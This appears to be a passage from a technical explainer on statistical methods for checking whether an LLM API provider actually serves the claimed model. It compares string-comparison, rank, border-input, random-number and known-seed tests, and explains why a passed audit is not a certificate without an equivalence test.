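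Within one check, the tester may want to stop early or continue after a disagreement. Ray and Thakkar use confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops, which avoids the higher risk of error from extending a fixed plan. But the tester can't pool results from before and after a change of model, because they come from two different systems.

A provider could still switch to a cheaper model between checks. To account for this, the tester can run each of the 2,995 tests at a random time in the month, with a random request, which averages about 100 tests a day. If the system agrees with the reference on all of them, the certificate covers the average disagreement rate over the whole month, including any hours when another model was running. This works only if the provider can't tell the tests from other requests.

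## Comparing language models whose answers vary

Counting disagreements works only if each system gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. If answers are sampled, two identical copies of a model that says "yes" with probability 0.6 disagree on 48% of questions, so one differing answer is almost no evidence that two systems behave differently.

On real hardware, answers still vary under greedy decoding, which should remove this variation. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several services under greedy decoding, and no answer exactly matched the same model's output on their own machines. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention an experiment in which a model produced 80 different texts from 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions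 affects the last digits of the result. A busy server changes that order as it groups requests differently. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there.

The claim must therefore be distributional equivalence, which means that the service and the reference have the same answer probabilities for every prompt. A tester who has the reference's weights can calculate its probabilities, but can only learn about the service's probabilities by collecting answers.

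### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose an answer can take n different forms, and let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the two systems' probabilities, which is twice the total variation. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that distinguishing identical distributions from ones at least ε apart takes

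max(n<sup>2/3</sup>/ε<sup>4/3</sup>, n<sup>1/2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup>)

answers from each system, up to a constant factor. Estimating a whole distribution takes about n/ε<sup>2</sup>. The formula is for a tester who is right two times out of three, but greater certainty is cheap. In the bound that *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives, the term with n<sup>2/3</sup> grows only with the cube root of ln(1/δ).

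The test of Chan and colleagues counts how often each answer i occurs in the two samples, X<sub>i</sub> and Y<sub>i</sub> times, and adds up

((X<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> − X<sub>i</sub> − Y<sub>i</sub>)/(X<sub>i</sub> + Y<sub>i</sub>).

An answer adds 1 if it occurs twice in one sample and never in the other, subtracts 1 if it occurs once in each, and adds 0 if it occurs only once in total, so all the evidence comes from repeated answers. For identical systems the additions and subtractions cancel on average, but for different systems repeats within a sample are more common than matches between samples, and the total grows.

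The table applies the formula to a single prompt with ε = 0.1, leaving out the constant factor.

| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Answers needed from each system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 140 |
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One token from Llama 3's vocabulary | 128,256 | 55,000 |
| A text of 50 such tokens | 10<sup>255</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>171</sup> |

The last row is a worst case, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish that no model would write. But even with ten plausible tokens at each position, the formula gives about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup>. A sample of realistic size is unlikely to contain any long text twice, and if it doesn't, the total is zero whichever models the tester is comparing.

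Practical tests compare chosen features of the text, so they can miss any difference that leaves those features unchanged. Benchmark accuracy is one such feature. Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% on the MMLU knowledge test for Llama 3 70B and 77.84% for a version with 8-bit weights, a gap too small for an ordinary audit to detect. Asking a model for its name is even less informative. Models usually identified their family correctly but not their size or precision, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made other companies' models give the wrong name.

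### Comparing the strings

Gao and colleagues compare texts position by position. In their simulations, they typically draw 250 answers from the reference and 250 from the service, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then calculate the distance between the two systems as

similarity within the reference's answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two.

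This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy. For one-word answers, similarity is the probability that two answers match. In the example, the model says "yes" with probability 0.6 and the copy says "yes" with probability 0.9. Two answers from the model match with probability 0.52, two from the copy with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

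Chance alone can produce a positive distance between identical systems. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle all the answers, split them into two new groups and calculate the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original one, the tester flags the service.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It can also miss differences between models because it compares each position separately. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Each position is "yes" half the time in both models, so the distance is zero, although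 the models never give the same answer.

For the audit of 31 Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues accepted either of two precisions as honest, 32-bit or 16-bit. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. An honest provider uses one of the two, and comparing it with that one causes a false alarm at most 1% of the time, so the combined rule does too. Perplexity's endpoints failed on all the models tested. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this.)

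Mixing models weakens the test considerably. Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. The test then flagged the mixture about as often as it would an honest service.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A provider that sees the same prompt ten times may suspect an audit. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the service only once. They use ordinary prompts from real conversations, and proceed as follows:

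1. For each prompt, get one answer from the service and generate 100 answers with the reference on a local machine.
2. Score each answer using the reference. At every position, the reference ranks all possible tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer contains, so an answer full of improbable words scores high.
3. Note where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random.
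4. After 100 prompts, check whether these ranks are spread evenly, using a standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises).

If the service runs the reference, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any position in the order. A cheaper model tends to choose words to which the reference assigns lower probability, so its answers cluster near one end.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, their rank test averaged 0.39 and the string comparison averaged 0.21. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged 0.05, the same as flagging 5% of services at random.

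On one commercial service for Mistral, the string comparison flagged a difference in every run, while the rank test did so in 19% of runs. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the string comparison's rate to 21%.

### Prompts that are almost a tie

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts after which two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model divides its token scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01. That token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001. Near temperature zero, a change too small to affect most answers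 can therefore turn an even split into the same answer almost every time.

To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers differ. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. A later check takes three new one-token answers per prompt.

With so few answers, an earlier token can fail to appear by chance, so the tester can't treat every missing token as a sign of change. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers miss one of them with probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 25%. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measure how much the tokens' proportions have changed and average this over the five prompts. At prices like those of GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the string comparison at similar accuracy.

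They found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run on 53 endpoints over 23 days, they detected eight lasting changes, one of which matched a public notice that the provider had redirected requests to a different model. However, the method compares a service with its own past behavior, so a provider that has used the wrong model from the beginning will pass every check.

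### Asking for a random number

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. With only 100 possible answers, it is feasible to compare two models' distributions.

The full set has ten such questions in four languages, and Bruckner put them to 165 models. To judge a service, the tester averages the distances between its answer distributions and those of a trusted deployment. A stricter threshold on this average rejects more genuine models but accepts fewer impostors. When the threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, both are 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 9.5% with 16 combinations and 15 answers to each (240 requests).

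Those error rates come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. Comparing different providers of the same model is harder. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves, 0.227 between providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. Of 34 pairs of providers, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The providers in these pairs may have been running different weights, or the same weights with different settings, and a tester can't determine which from the distance alone.

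### Fixing the random numbers

Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, removes the randomness instead of averaging over it. To sample a token, common software takes the model's score for each token, adds a random number multiplied by the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total. A generator produces the random numbers from a starting number called the seed. A tester who knows the provider's seed can reproduce the random numbers and predict the answer.

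At temperature 1, with the logarithms of its probabilities as scores, the yes-or-no model has scores of −0.51 for "yes" and −0.92 for "no". If the random numbers added to these are 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the totals are −0.41 and −0.02, so the reference must say "no". The copy that says "yes" with probability 0.9 has scores of −0.11 and −2.30. With the same random numbers, its totals are −0.01 and −1.40, so it says "yes", and this single differing answer is again evidence that the copy doesn't match the reference.

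Rounding still causes some differences between machines running the unaltered model, though more than 98% of tokens matched in the experiments. The tester therefore measures how far each token's total falls short of the winning total (0.39 for the copy's "yes"), caps extreme values and averages over many tokens. This method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8-bit numbers is subtler and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

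A simpler check, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the answers are on average under the reference. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average matched. This adjustment did not defeat the test with a known seed.

At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, so anyone with the weights can already use the method on greedy answers. But a provider could run the right model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. A provider willing to cooperate further could run the model in a secure part of the processor that can prove which weights it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

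| Test | Size of a typical check | What the tester needs besides the service |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison (Gao and colleagues) | 250 answers | 250 answers from the reference |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 answers | The reference's weights |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | 15 tokens | Earlier answers from the same service |
| Random choices (Bruckner) | 240 one-word answers | A trusted deployment of the model |
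| Known seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | 300 to 5,000 tokens | The weights, the sampling code and a provider that accepts a seed |

### An honest provider has many possible distributions

Two honest providers can run the same weights and still give different distributions of answers. The model that answers "yes" with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 does so with probability 0.69 at temperature 0.5. Providers also exclude improbable tokens, penalize repetition, put their own instructions (a system prompt) before the user's text, and store weights at different precisions. They rarely document all of these choices.

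The tester therefore needs a list of acceptable configurations, and the claim becomes that the service answers as the reference would under at least one of them. *API-TAIL* is a test built for this claim, with lists of 16 to 19 configurations that vary in temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision.

For each token of an answer, the test calculates the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability under the reference, and subtracts the surprisal expected at that point. For the yes-or-no model, "yes" has a surprisal of 0.51 and "no" has 0.92. The expected surprisal is 0.67, so the differences are −0.16 and +0.24. The test adds up these differences over the whole answer and divides by their standard deviation. Genuine answers then score zero on average, while an answer from another model may contain words to which the reference gives low probability and score much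 higher.

A provider's settings shift the scores of all its answers together. The test compensates by finding the temperature that brings the sum of the audit's scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a normal curve, 200 genuine answers would include 0.27 such answers on average. Some honest configurations produce more, so the researchers simulated audits of every configuration on the list and set the limit on this count high enough that none would fail more than 5% of the time. For 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

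They tried it on 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and long ones of up to 400. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 3.5% for short answers and 0.2% for long ones with Qwen, and 0.3% and 6.9% with Gemma. If the list of configurations had not included penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers.

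The researchers partly assumed that the "honest" endpoints were honest. They relied on the providers' disclosures and on a short check that each endpoint applied the temperature setting, and providers did not disclose the precision of some endpoints. The researchers set aside another ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or did not apply the temperature setting. One that added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

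To measure power, the researchers mixed answers from other models with genuine ones they had generated themselves. The table gives the probability of detecting a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B (third-party provider) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B (developer's platform) | 0.42 | 0.00 |
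| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When the answers were long, the test rarely detected one substitute, the previous Qwen release as served on the developer's platform. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, it detected the substitution in only 7% of cases.

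With a substitution rate of 10%, an audit of 200 requests will almost certainly sample the substitute, because the probability that every request reaches the right model is 0.9<sup>200</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. On average, 20 of the answers come from the substitute. The limit for Qwen's short answers is seven, so at least eight answers must score above 3 for the audit to detect the substitution. Unless some genuine answers also score that high, about two in five of the substituted ones must do so. But most answers from a closely related model are ones that the claimed model could easily have written.

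Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that developed *API-TAIL*, also ran the rival tests in adapted form. They gave the string comparison two answers per prompt from each side, while Gao and colleagues had used an average of ten, and they set the limits of both rivals to cover all the configurations on the list. Under these conditions, the string comparison and the rank test never detected the main substitutes in short answers. A separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also had zero power. These results show how much harder the task becomes when many configurations count as honest, but independent researchers have not yet repeated the comparison.

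### Why passing is not a certificate

In all these tests, a provider passes unless the evidence against it is strong, which limits the risk of a false accusation. A certificate has to limit the opposite risk, that a dishonest provider passes. This is the failure probability δ, which is one minus the power. A provider that sends a tenth of its requests for short answers to the third-party version of Qwen3.6-27B passes *API-TAIL* with probability 0.67, so δ would be 0.67 if the tester took a pass as a certificate.

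Repeating the audit can reduce δ. Eight independent audits would all miss this substitution with probability 0.67<sup>8</sup>, or about 4%. But the endpoint with the highest false-alarm rate would fail at least one of the eight about 25% of the time. Repetition would hardly help detect the Qwen release that the test missed in long answers.

The test's power does support a certificate if the tester can justify an assumption about the substitute. Suppose the tester knows that the only cheaper model the provider could be using is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When that model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it in practically every simulated audit, so a pass is good evidence that the provider uses it for less than a tenth of requests. The assumption plays the same role as a fault domain in testing finite-state machines.

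Without such an assumption, a service that differs from the reference is more likely to pass a test for differences when the tester collects less data. Suppose the tester asks a service one yes-or-no question 100 times, and the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.6. A standard test at the 5% level passes any service that answers "yes" between 51 and 69 times. A service whose true probability is 0.65 passes about 83% of the time, and it would pass more often if the tester collected only ten answers.

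Small samples can't establish exact equality, but very large samples create the opposite problem. Different hardware almost never gives exactly the same probabilities, so with enough answers even an honest provider will usually fail. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could already tell the providers apart in nearly all of their pairs.

### Fixing a tolerated difference in advance

The solution is an equivalence test, which reverses the usual presumption. Before collecting any answers, the tester chooses the largest acceptable difference, Δ. The test presumes that the difference is at least Δ, and the service passes only if the data are strong evidence that it is smaller.

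In the yes-or-no example, let Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The tester wants to certify that the service says "yes" with a probability between 0.55 and 0.65, so the data must rule out both 0.55 or less and 0.65 or more. With 1,040 answers, the service passes if it says "yes" between 599 and 650 times. The table shows how often different services pass this test and the standard test with 100 answers.

| True probability of "yes" | Passes the standard test (100 answers) | Passes the equivalence test (1,040 answers) |
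|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (same as the reference) | 95% | 90% |
| 0.65 | 83% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 82% | 5% |

With 100 answers, no result could pass the equivalence test, because the margin of error would be about 0.08 in either direction. Too little data now leads to a refusal instead of a pass. The number of answers needed is approximately

p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.645)<sup>2</sup>/Δ<sup>2</sup>,

where p is the reference's probability of "yes". One 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of certifying a bad service, and the other from the 10% risk of refusing an identical one, split between the two ends of the range. Halving Δ quadruples the number. If the tester can't calculate p from the reference's weights and has to estimate it from samples, about 2,080 answers from each system are necessary.

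A certificate for 25 such questions requires the service to pass on every one. The tester can keep the 5% level for each question, since a service outside the tolerance on any question has at most a 5% chance of passing on that question, and so at most a 5% chance of passing on all 25. But a service identical to the reference would pass on all 25 only 7% of the time (0.9<sup>25</sup>). Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,950 answers per question, or nearly 49,000 in total.

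Tolerance requires many more sampled answers if the claim covers the whole distribution of answers. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) defines the task as distinguishing distributions within η of each other from distributions more than ε apart. Setting η to zero gives the ordinary test for equality. Chan and colleagues explain that, for a fixed ε and n possible answers, a tolerant test can require about n/log n samples instead of n<sup>2/3</sup>. For a single token from Llama 3's vocabulary, that is roughly 11,000 instead of 2,500, before constant factors. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) shows that the number of extra samples depends on η/ε<sup>2</sup>, so a sufficiently small tolerance adds few. For whole texts, both kinds of test need too many samples to run, so a practical certificate has to be about chosen features,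 such as how often a model refuses, calls a tool correctly or writes code that runs.

The tester also needs a reason for choosing Δ. Karvonen and colleagues suggest making a change to the reference that the tester would accept, such as 8-bit working memory, and measuring how far it moves the test's result. Any service that moves the result further counts as misconfigured. One honest implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit change did, and they left it out of their main definition of acceptable behaviour. Whether a difference of that size matters depends on what the customer uses the model for.

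Model developers are well placed to choose the features and the tolerance, because they have the reference and know how it should behave. In 2025, Moonshot AI published a test suite, the K2 Vendor Verifier, for companies that host its model Kimi K2. It compares the tool calls made by a host's version with those made by a reference implementation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts scored only 61% to 72% similarity. To turn such a score into a certificate, the developer would have to state the lowest acceptable similarity in advance and require enough test requests to rule out anything lower.
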